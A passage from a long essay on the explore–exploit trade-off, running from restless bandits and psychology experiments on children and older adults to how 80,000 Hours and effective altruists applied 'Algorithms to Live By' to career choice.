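All these guarantees assume that a machine's payout rate stays the same. In a restless bandit problem, the rates change over time, as when a restaurant loses its chef. A low score may then be out of date, and the gambler can find out only by playing that machine again.

*The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1994) proved that restless bandits are PSPACE-complete, even when nothing about the machines is random. They are therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Christian understated this difficulty in the 80,000 Hours interview when he called the problem "NP-complete", a label for the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. PSPACE includes every NP-complete problem and probably much harder ones.

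The proof doesn't rule out a fast method, because nobody has shown that such problems need more than a reasonable amount of time. It also concerns perfect play in the worst case, so a gambler may still do well with a rough rule. Christian advised exploring more when the world changes faster, and Wiblin added that old results should then count for less. Win-stay, lose-shift is the extreme case, since it uses only the last pull, but this is less of a fault when older results are out of date. Christian guessed that it would still beat chance, but said he would have to check the literature.

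## Childhood, old age and whether people explore too much

Mathematicians had worked out how a gambler ought to play, and an early psychology experiment suggested that people explore far too much.

### Two lights and a thousand trials

In 1966 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards ran an experiment with two lights. One of the two came on in each of 1,000 trials, and the more frequent light came on 60 per cent of the time for some participants and 70 per cent for others. On each trial a participant could watch, which earned nothing, or bet on a light without learning the result until the end of the experiment. A correct bet won five cents and a wrong one lost five. Participants therefore explored only by watching and exploited only by betting.

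In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Christian said that with 60–40 odds the best plan was to watch 38 times and then bet on whichever light had come on more often. Participants watched 505 times on average.

After 38 looks, a person has about an 89 per cent chance of picking the right light. But 38 is the best number only if a wrong bet costs nothing. With a five-cent penalty, someone who knew that the odds were 60–40, but not which light they favoured, would do best to settle on nearly 100 looks, and would win about $8.60 on average. Someone who watched 505 times and then always bet on the better light would win about $4.95. So participants watched too much, but by less than if 38 were the best number.

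The way they bet may have cost them even more money. Many participants bet on each light in about the same proportion as they had seen it come on. With 60–40 odds, that wins only 52 per cent of the time, and 495 such bets would earn about a dollar. This mistake had nothing to do with exploring, because placing a bet gave participants no information about the lights.

Robert Wiblin, interviewing Christian, called the experiment terrible. In ordinary life, people get something while they explore, such as a meal at a disappointing restaurant, and they find out how their choices turned out. In the experiment, they had to give up all earnings to learn, and the ideal player then had to press a button 962 times with no response. Wiblin also thought the odds were unusually close. He argued that people's instincts suit ordinary problems, so we can learn little from their failure at such an odd one.

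I find the point about earnings less damaging than Wiblin did. Exploring without pay is less attractive, so participants had a reason to do less of it than usual, yet they did more. His argument holds only if people explore out of habit and don't adjust when exploring is unpaid, which would be worth knowing. The boredom is harder to dismiss, because a few cents is poor compensation for pressing a button hundreds of times and never seeing a light.

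Christian agreed with much of this and added another explanation. He thought, but wasn't certain, that the experimenters had told participants the odds were fixed. But psychologists have a long history of lying to the people they study, so participants may have doubted this and played as if it were a restless bandit, whose odds can change. They would then lose confidence in a light while betting without seeing the results, and would occasionally stop to check. Participants did keep switching between watching and betting.

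*Information versus reward in a changing world* (Navarro and Newell, 2014) tested this idea with 108 online workers in the United States. Each played five games of 50 trials, in which one light came on 70 per cent of the time. For one group, the more frequent light occasionally changed, and they were warned of this in the instructions. People in the unchanging games watched more during the first ten trials and less afterwards, as they should have, but they still went back to check. Their choices best matched a player who expects a change on 3.5 per cent of trials, when the true rate was zero. In the changing games, the best-matching player expects a change on 7.5 per cent of trials, when the true rate was 1.6 per cent.

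Navarro and Newell argue that wrongly expecting change is a safer mistake than wrongly expecting stability. In their simulated games, a player who never expected a change scored 29 points when the odds were stable and −11 when they changed. A player who allowed for a 5 per cent chance of change on each trial scored 21 and 15 respectively. The first mistake therefore lowered the score by 8 points and the second by 26.

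This supports Christian's explanation but doesn't settle it. The model had ten adjustable numbers to match 25 data points per person, and someone who checks the lights out of curiosity would look much like someone who suspects a change. The warning itself also seems to have had little effect. Some people in both groups had the same first game, and they behaved alike. The groups differed on identical games only later, after one had experienced some real changes. But with only about eighteen people per group in each comparison, a modest effect of the warning could easily have gone unnoticed.

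Curiosity is a serious rival explanation. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) describes an experiment in which 57 participants searched for a goal, with no reward or progress report along the way. They learned to avoid traps, yet spent a growing share of their time in a part of the environment where their actions had random results. Money still mattered to them. In later rounds, people whose goal was worth less tended to search for longer, as a diner with a mediocre favourite should.

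### Short games and long games

None of this shows whether people respond to the horizon. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the number of choices left and keep everything else the same.

*Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* (2023) reports two such experiments, with 78 and 84 children. The children often chose the option they knew less about, even when its average reward so far was lower. They did this more in long games than in short ones, as they should according to the horizon argument. But the difference was small enough to leave some doubt, since it only just passed the usual statistical test in each experiment, and in the second the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero.

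In both experiments, children who reported a more unpredictable childhood were less likely to choose the informative option. Christian's advice for a changing world seems to suggest the opposite. Change makes old knowledge less reliable, which is a reason to explore, but it also reduces the value of exploring because new knowledge goes out of date sooner. A child who has learned to expect change may reasonably give more weight to the second effect. The result is only a correlation, though, and unpredictable homes differ from stable ones in many other ways.

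### Life's casino

Christian and Griffiths apply the horizon argument to a whole life. Christian told 80,000 Hours that small children have "burst through the doors of life's casino" and have 80 years to play, so they should start by pulling levers at random and putting every object in their mouths at least once.

*Algorithms to Live By* takes the idea that childhood is a time for exploring from Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley. Children can't tie their shoes, plan ahead or concentrate, so they seem incompetent if we judge them by how well they exploit. But they are very good at pressing buttons and dropping one toy for the next, which is how they find out what is in the world. Exploring brings little immediate reward, but Gopnik argues that children can do it because parents, grandparents and babysitters provide for them.

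Gopnik (2020) gave the full argument in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, while children in foraging societies take at least fifteen years. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60 per cent of the calories the child burns at rest, compared with about 20 per cent for an adult. Gopnik thinks a childhood that lasts so long and uses so much energy probably evolved because it helps people learn. She compares it to simulated annealing, a method in which a computer searches for the best solution by making large, almost random changes at first and then smaller and smaller ones. A computer that makes only small improvements from the start can get stuck on a solution that is better than all similar ones but much worse than a very different one.

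Much of the argument for exploring in childhood doesn't depend on the horizon, though the casino comparison makes it sound that way. Young children would have two reasons to explore even if they had no more years ahead than anyone else: they know very little, so almost anything they try can teach them something, and adults feed and protect them while they make mistakes.

Some of Gopnik's own examples suggest that a long future isn't enough to make young animals explore. A newly hatched chick has its whole life ahead, but it starts with a narrow set of skills that already work, and it grows up quickly. In one experiment, young rats preferred to approach a signal that came before a shock rather than an uninformative one, while adult rats did the opposite. The young rats were especially likely to do this when their mother was present, which made exploring safer without making their lives longer.

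### Do children explore more, and do they do it at random?

Children explore more than adults in most experiments that compare them. Emily Liquin and Gopnik gave preschoolers and adults blocks to place on a machine. White striped and black spotted blocks earned a reward, while black striped blocks carried a penalty. After one penalty, adults tended to decide that, say, all black blocks were bad. They then avoided those blocks and so never discovered their mistake. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the real rule.

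Gopnik concedes that adults almost always do better than children on laboratory tasks, so results like this one are exceptions. *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) reports the more usual pattern, using combined data from 281 people aged 5 to 55. Participants had 25 choices to earn as much as they could from a grid of 64 tiles, and with each choice they could uncover a new tile or return to one they had already tried. Neighbouring tiles gave similar rewards. The youngest children uncovered the most tiles, but they earned less than older participants, and the best tile they found was usually worse too. Among five- to eight-year-olds, average earnings fell towards the end of a round because the children kept leaving good tiles to try others.

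The same habit therefore helped children with the blocks and hurt them on the grid. With the blocks, participants could correct a false belief only by risking another penalty. On the grid, a few good tiles were enough to show where to look, and participants had only 25 choices in which to benefit from finding them.

Children's exploration may be less random than the casino comparison suggests. Psychologists distinguish random exploration, in which people choose haphazardly, from directed exploration, in which they pick the options they are most uncertain about. Someone who clicked on the grid at random would uncover about 21 different tiles in 25 choices. Five- and six-year-olds uncovered more than that, which means they were avoiding tiles they had already seen. They also strongly preferred tiles next to the one they had just chosen.

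Giron and colleagues estimated both kinds of exploration with a model much like the upper confidence bound rule, but with some randomness in the choice. The bonus for uncertain tiles fell steeply until the age of about nine, and the randomness did so until about eight. Until about thirteen, children also got better at using one tile to predict others further away.

Eric Schulz and colleagues had used the same kind of grid in 2019 with 110 children aged 7 to 11 and 50 adults. They found that children did more directed exploring than adults but were not reliably more random. The two studies' results are compatible if most of the randomness disappears by age eight, because a sample that starts at seven would miss the decline. The studies aren't fully independent, however, since 79 of the 281 participants in the later one came from the earlier one.

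Choosing at random is a crude way to explore. A child who seeks out what is still uncertain is closer to the better algorithms than the toddler Christian describes, who pulls the levers at random.

### Is it because they have longer to live?

I doubt that the horizon explains much of the difference between children and adults. Everyone had 25 choices on the grid, so a five-year-old had no more use for a discovery than a fifty-year-old. Any effect of a long life ahead must come from a habit that children bring to the task, perhaps one that evolved because it usually helps.

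Even then, a shrinking horizon would not explain when exploration declines. In the restaurant example, a diner with either 75 or 71 years of dinners left should keep exploring unless the favourite is worth more than 0.99. Losing several years from a long horizon has almost no effect on the best strategy, and the large effects come near the end. If the horizon were the main cause, exploration would hardly change between the ages of five and nine and would fall fastest in old age. Giron and colleagues instead found a steep fall in childhood and no clear change from then until 55. Growing knowledge fits that pattern better because people learn the most basic things first. The gradual loss of adult protection also fits it better.

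Adolescents are another difficulty for the idea that people explore less because they have fewer years left. Gopnik and her colleagues asked people of different ages to explain why characters in a story approached or avoided things such as a trampoline. When the evidence favored the situation over the characters' personalities as the explanation, preschoolers readily accepted this, while school-age children and adults tended to insist on personality. Teenagers were as flexible as the preschoolers. The study tested openness to unusual explanations, which is quite different from choosing between slot machines. But if it does measure exploration, as Gopnik believes, then exploration can increase with age even as the number of years left falls.

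*Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* (2023) suggests that exploring early may be wise both because children have more time ahead of them and because they know less, but describes the cause of the shift towards exploiting as still unclear. Comparisons between age groups can't easily separate the two explanations, because people nearly always know more by the time they have less time left. Giron and colleagues also compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up.

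### Fewer friends by choice

In old age, the time left is short enough that it should affect how much people explore. People's social circles almost always shrink as they get older. The Stanford psychologist Laura Carstensen argued that older people narrow their circles largely by choice, whereas the traditional explanation was that they are frailer and withdraw from society. According to *Algorithms to Live By*, she and her colleagues found that older people mostly let go of acquaintances and concentrate on close friends and family.

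Carstensen and Barbara Fredrickson asked people whom they would rather spend half an hour with: a member of their immediate family, the author of a book they had recently read, or a new acquaintance who seemed to share their interests. Older people preferred the family member, while younger people were just as keen on the other two. But when younger people imagined they were about to move across the country, they also chose the family member. In another study, older people imagined a medical breakthrough that would give them twenty more years, and their preferences became indistinguishable from those of young people.

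This is much better evidence for the horizon explanation than any of the research on children, because the researchers changed how much time people imagined having and left their age alone. But someone about to move away will soon see less of their family, and may want half an hour with a parent for that reason, even if they care little about making new friends. An extra twenty years also makes time with family less scarce. A slot machine doesn't become more valuable because the gambler is about to leave. The choices were also imaginary, and people may choose differently in real life.

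Christian and Griffiths use the same idea to explain why meeting new people is exciting at university but can be painful in a retirement home. They say the stage of life is only part of the reason, which seems right, since people often move into a retirement home after losing their health or a spouse.

Christian and Griffiths also predict that life should get better with age. Exploring brings many disappointments and few discoveries, so people who have finished exploring should enjoy themselves more. Carstensen found that older people tend to be happier than younger adults with the friends and family they have, and that they often feel better emotionally too. But the prediction depends on people's favourites lasting. Restaurants can close and old friends can die, and someone who has stopped meeting new people will find it hard to replace lost friends.

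*Algorithms to Live By* advises young people to learn from what older people know without copying their habits. A grandfather's restaurant recommendation is worth listening to because it draws on decades of experience. But if he eats at the same place at five o'clock every day, his grandchildren needn't do the same, because they have more years left to enjoy any better place they find.

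## How rationalists and effective altruists used the chapter, 2016 to 2026

General reviewers liked *Algorithms to Live By* but wrote little about slot machines. Boing Boing (2016) praised it as an introduction to computer science. Its reviewer thought the original part was two ideas: sparing other people needless calculation, and not blaming oneself when more calculation would not have given a surer answer. Kirkus Reviews called the book "dense but lucid" and found some examples more meaningful than others.

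Two overlapping groups, rationalists and effective altruists, took more interest in the chapter on exploring. Rationalists are an online community that tries to reason better, often by borrowing from probability theory and computer science. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In June 2016, Julia Galef interviewed Christian and Griffiths on Rationally Speaking, a podcast popular with rationalists, in the episode *Tom Griffiths and Brian Christian on "Algorithms to Live By"*. They discussed how to plan a career and what to do when real life doesn't match an algorithm's assumptions.

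### An analogy already in use

Some effective altruists knew the idea before the book came out. In an earlier blog post, *Exploration and exploitation*, Ben Kuhn wrote that he learned it from a professor who was advising him on which classes to take. Kuhn's example is the design of an aeroplane wing. A designer who makes only small improvements can get stuck with a mediocre wing, so it helps, as in simulated annealing, to try very different designs early on, while there is still time to refine them.

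Kuhn concluded that people should explore a lot when young. He thought that most don't, because they copy conspicuous prodigies who settled early and because exploring usually disappoints in the short run. He called settling too soon "premature exploitation". William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, approved in a comment and suggested another rule from computing, starting with whichever part might make the whole plan fail.

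Another commenter objected that people learn useful skills by exploiting, so specialising early needn't be premature. Someone who spends two years in the wrong job has usually learned something they can use in the next one, whereas a computer gains nothing from a week of refining a bad wing.

In 2016 an effective altruist applied the explore-or-exploit idea to charitable spending, without mentioning the book. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, expected to give away about $100 million that year, while effective altruists were spending perhaps $10 million on finding better things to fund. Finding a better charity is worth more when there is more money left to give, just as finding a better restaurant is worth more to a diner with more nights left in town. One commenter suggested giving 90 per cent to the cause that looked best and 10 per cent to others at random. Another replied that 10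 per cent was too little if some causes might be more than ten times as good as others.

### Too much exploring or too little?

One rationalist who reviewed the book chapter by chapter made a small change of habit. When a new set of options is likely to last, such as the cafés in a new city, the reviewer now tries another new one before going back to a good one. The reviewer was about 66 per cent confident that this was an improvement, and worried about having adopted it partly because people admire explorers.

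The laboratory evidence in the chapter seems to support the opposite change, since participants explored too much. The reviewer accepted that people explore too much in extreme cases but doubted that they generally do, because experiments like Tversky and Edwards's were unusually favourable to exploiting.

The same reviewer thought some of the book's examples were weak. The 37 per cent rule for flat-hunting fails 63 per cent of the time, and a tenant cares a great deal about what happens then. Unlike slot machines, options in ordinary life also affect each other's value. Finding a good library makes a quiet café less useful, while working in one team at a company can make it more useful to work in another.

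Deep Dish's *The Embarrassing Problem of Premature Exploitation*, a blog post that draws on the book and also circulated among rationalists, is much bolder. It states as rules that people should explore early and that "we're not exploring nearly enough".

The second rule doesn't follow from the first. The bandit problem can show how much people should explore, but we also need to know how much they explore now to conclude that they explore too little. The blogger even writes that people already explore when young and exploit when old, as the mathematics suggests they should.

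To fill the gap, the blogger compares us to walkers who stop for a picnic on a small hill in the mist and never find the much taller peak nearby. Junk food, video games and an early salary keep people on the small hill because their rewards are so reliable. This could explain why someone would settle too soon. But the blogger assumes the conclusion by telling the reader about a taller peak that the walkers don't know exists. If there might be no such peak, and the walk down is long, staying on the small hill may be the right decision.

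The blogger's better argument is that jobs and industries now change quickly. To see the effect, suppose the restaurants in the diner's town occasionally all change at once, each getting a new random value, and the diner notices immediately. If this happens every hundred nights on average, the diner should keep trying new places until one is worth at least 0.91, and will spend about ten nights in every hundred exploring. If it happens every ten nights on average, the diner should accept any place worth at least 0.76, but will spend about three nights in every ten exploring. Faster change is therefore a reason to explore more often and to be less choosy each time.

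Even so, people explore too little only if they underestimate how fast things change. The volunteers in Navarro and Newell's experiment overestimated it.

### A career as twenty pulls

The longest attempt to apply the chapter was the 80,000 Hours interview of 2018. Benjamin Todd suggested thinking of each job as a pull of a lever. If a job lasts one to three years and a career lasts forty, a person has perhaps ten or twenty pulls.

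80,000 Hours' career guide at the time advised people who were confident about a path to pursue it, with a backup plan. It advised those who were unsure to plan on trying several paths over a few years, perhaps before graduate school. Todd told Christian that reading about upper confidence bounds had made him doubt the advice to try several paths. He suggested that perhaps people should start at once with whichever path could plausibly turn out best, and switch later if it doesn't.

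For example, someone with one exciting but uncertain option and three duller ones might spend a year on each under the old advice. Under Todd's alternative, they would start with the exciting one and might never try the rest.

Christian replied that Todd was describing two known strategies, optimism and random exploration that gradually declines, and that with both, regret grows only logarithmically. That guarantee is little help in choosing a career, because it is so loose over a small number of tries. After twenty pulls on the 70 and 30 per cent machines, UCB1 guarantees a loss of no more than about 62 wins compared with perfect play, while playing the worse machine every time would lose only eight.

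Christian also said that, on one of these strategies, a 24-year-old who really likes their first job should try another, however good the first one is. This is too strong. Suppose that someone has time for 20 jobs of two years each, can move freely, and knows after one job how it compares with the others on offer. By the same calculation as for restaurants, they should keep the first job if it is better than about 81 per cent of the alternatives. On average, they would try between four and five jobs over about nine years, including the first two years in the job they keep.

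Later in the conversation, Todd described a similar rule for people who can tell whether a job is, say, in the top tenth of those open to them. The threshold in this rule falls as time runs out.

### Where a job differs from a slot machine

The twenty-pull model assumes that a bad choice wastes only the time spent on it. Christian thought people worry too much about the downside. A friend of his, an engineer at Google, wanted to start a company. When the friend's manager warned that it would probably fail, the friend asked whether the manager would refuse to take him back in eighteen months. The manager admitted that he would gladly rehire him at the same salary or more.

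That is a good argument for an engineer whom Google wants back. Christian had a similar safety net when he became a writer, because he could always get an ordinary job with his computer science degree. People without a safety net can end up worse off than when they started. Todd mentioned people who burn out in a job they hate, and people who borrow heavily to train as lawyers and then find they dislike the law. When Christian was considering graduate school in writing, his mentor told him to go only if the programme was funded, because debt would make it harder to take risks afterwards.

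Other people can also bear the losses. Christian's example was a project that gives away free wheat and destroys the local wheat economy. This changes the conditions for every later choice, so the standard bandit problem no longer applies.

Changing careers also sets a worker back. Suppose a worker has forty years left and one untried alternative, and each move, there or back, loses them the equivalent of six months in the best possible job. The alternative is then worth trying if the current job is worth less than about 0.73 on the diner's scale, compared with 0.82 if moving lost them nothing. A loss of this size rules out some experiments but leaves a strong case for quitting a mediocre job.

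It may also take years to find out whether a career suits someone. If it takes four years instead of two, a forty-year career contains ten pulls instead of twenty. The threshold for staying then falls from 0.82 to 0.76, even with no penalty for changing jobs.

The most serious difference between real choices and the chapter's slot machines is that people get better with practice. Robert Wiblin said that sampling works badly in music and academia, where the rewards go to the very best and someone who spends a third of their time on music will lose to those who spend all of it. Christian agreed that a person's first try at the violin brings no reward.

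Suppose one career is worth 0.6 in every two-year period, while another starts at 0.2 and improves by 0.1 each period until it reaches 1. Over forty years, the second is worth 16.4 and the first only 12. But someone who tried each for two years and kept whichever had been worth more would choose the first. That would be the right choice for a person with less than eighteen years left, because the second career wouldn't have time to catch up. When skill takes long to build, a short trial can mislead, and a long search leaves fewer years to benefit from practice.

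All of these differences except the changing conditions are reasons to explore less, or at least more carefully. Christian also pointed out that people can learn from each other's attempts, which favours exploring. Someone who tries a bad restaurant suffers alone, but if they find a good one, everybody can go. Each person would therefore prefer that somebody else explore. Scott Plagenhoef, an editor at the music magazine Pitchfork, told Christian and Griffiths that he deleted his favourite artists from his phone so that he would keep listening to new music, even though most of it was bad.

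Todd saw that this mattered for effective altruists, who have more reason to explore as a group than each would alone because they share what they learn. Wiblin added that the argument fails when explorers impose the risks on others.

### Ranking careers by their best tenth

Todd's doubt became the main recommendation in 80,000 Hours' *Career exploration*, which was still online in August 2026. The article advises most people to rank paths by how much good each would do if things went unusually well, meaning in the top 10 per cent of scenarios, and then to try one of the most promising. They should continue if it is going well and move to the next path on the list if they are not on track for the good scenario.

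People at the very start of a career can rank paths by how well each would go in its best 5 per cent of scenarios. If nothing works out, they should move to the best 20 per cent and eventually to the most likely outcome. Unlike UCB1, this rule takes into account how much time is left.

The ranking leaves out how long it takes to learn whether a path is working. The top tenth of outcomes could be equally good for a start-up that succeeds or fails within two years and a research career that takes ten years to do so. The start-up is the better one to try first, because a failure leaves time for many more attempts. 80,000 Hours does count a path as more worth trying if people can learn about it quickly, are uncertain about it, and might find it much better than their current best guess. On these grounds, it warns that a corporate job often teaches people little about their best path, because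 most who ask about one already know they don't want it in the long term.

The two conditions are that people have a backup plan and enough money and security to survive a failure, and that they take special care in what the organisation calls fragile fields, where it is easy to make things worse for everyone. The article also warns about careers such as academia, where people who leave the standard track find it hard to return.

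The case for aiming high depends on how much careers differ in the good they do. 80,000 Hours believes some paths do ten or a hundred times as much good as others. It calculates that someone who spent ten years finding a path ten times as good would achieve as much in the remaining thirty years as in 300 years on the original path.

But a search can fail, and if the ten years achieved nothing else and the old path stayed open, it would need about a 4 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. If the new path were only twice as good, rather than ten times, the search would need a 33 per cent chance. The argument is much stronger for someone who wants to do as much good as possible than for someone who wants to enjoy their work, because few people could enjoy a job ten times as much as a decent one. 80,000 Hours makes the same distinction.

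The older advice to sample several paths remains as a second strategy, mainly for people who are early in their careers and very uncertain. They can limit the downsides by trying the paths in a sensible order. For example, a graduate can try something unusual for a year or two and then go to graduate school, which puts them back on a standard track. Jess, a graduate in the article, spent several months in finance, confirmed that she didn't like it, and later began a PhD in psychology that kept careers in policy and writing open to her.

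80,000 Hours suggests making exploration the priority for 5 to 20 per cent of a career, or two to eight years, whereas the 37 per cent rule would imply about fifteen. The organisation chose a shorter period mainly because exploring has drawbacks and a second-best career is still valuable. It admits that the range is a judgement. The simple model of twenty jobs gives about nine years even when changing jobs has no drawbacks, so eight is a sensible upper limit for most people.

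### Evidence for quitting

80,000 Hours also tells people who are undecided about quitting to quit, if they can afford it. Its main evidence is an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, in which about 22,500 people struggling with a major decision agreed to flip a coin. Levitt asked them two and six months later whether they had made the change and how happy they were. According to 80,000 Hours, those who made a change on an important question gained 2.2 points on a ten-point happiness scale, though it would not be surprised if a repeat of the study found a smaller effect.

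The coin matters because people who choose to leave a job may have better prospects than those who stay. But participants could ignore the coin, so the experiment gives the most evidence about people undecided enough to let a coin sway them, and little about someone who is fairly content and wonders whether something better exists.

It is also evidence about quitting more than about exploring. A worker who has known for two years that a job is bad, and leaves for one they expect to be better, is exploiting what they know. If such people are happier afterwards, they may have been too slow to act on information they already had.

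The article also cites a study of "hot streaks", periods in which artists and scientists produce their best work. These tended to come after they had explored several areas. This fits the advice to explore first, but people who are talented or secure enough to experiment may be more likely to have a hot streak anyway. A biologist who moves between topics also keeps most of their skills and contacts, so the study supports exploring within a career better than it supports changing careers. 80,000 Hours recommends exploring within a career too, and suggests jobs at small companies, where people can practise many different skills without changing jobs.
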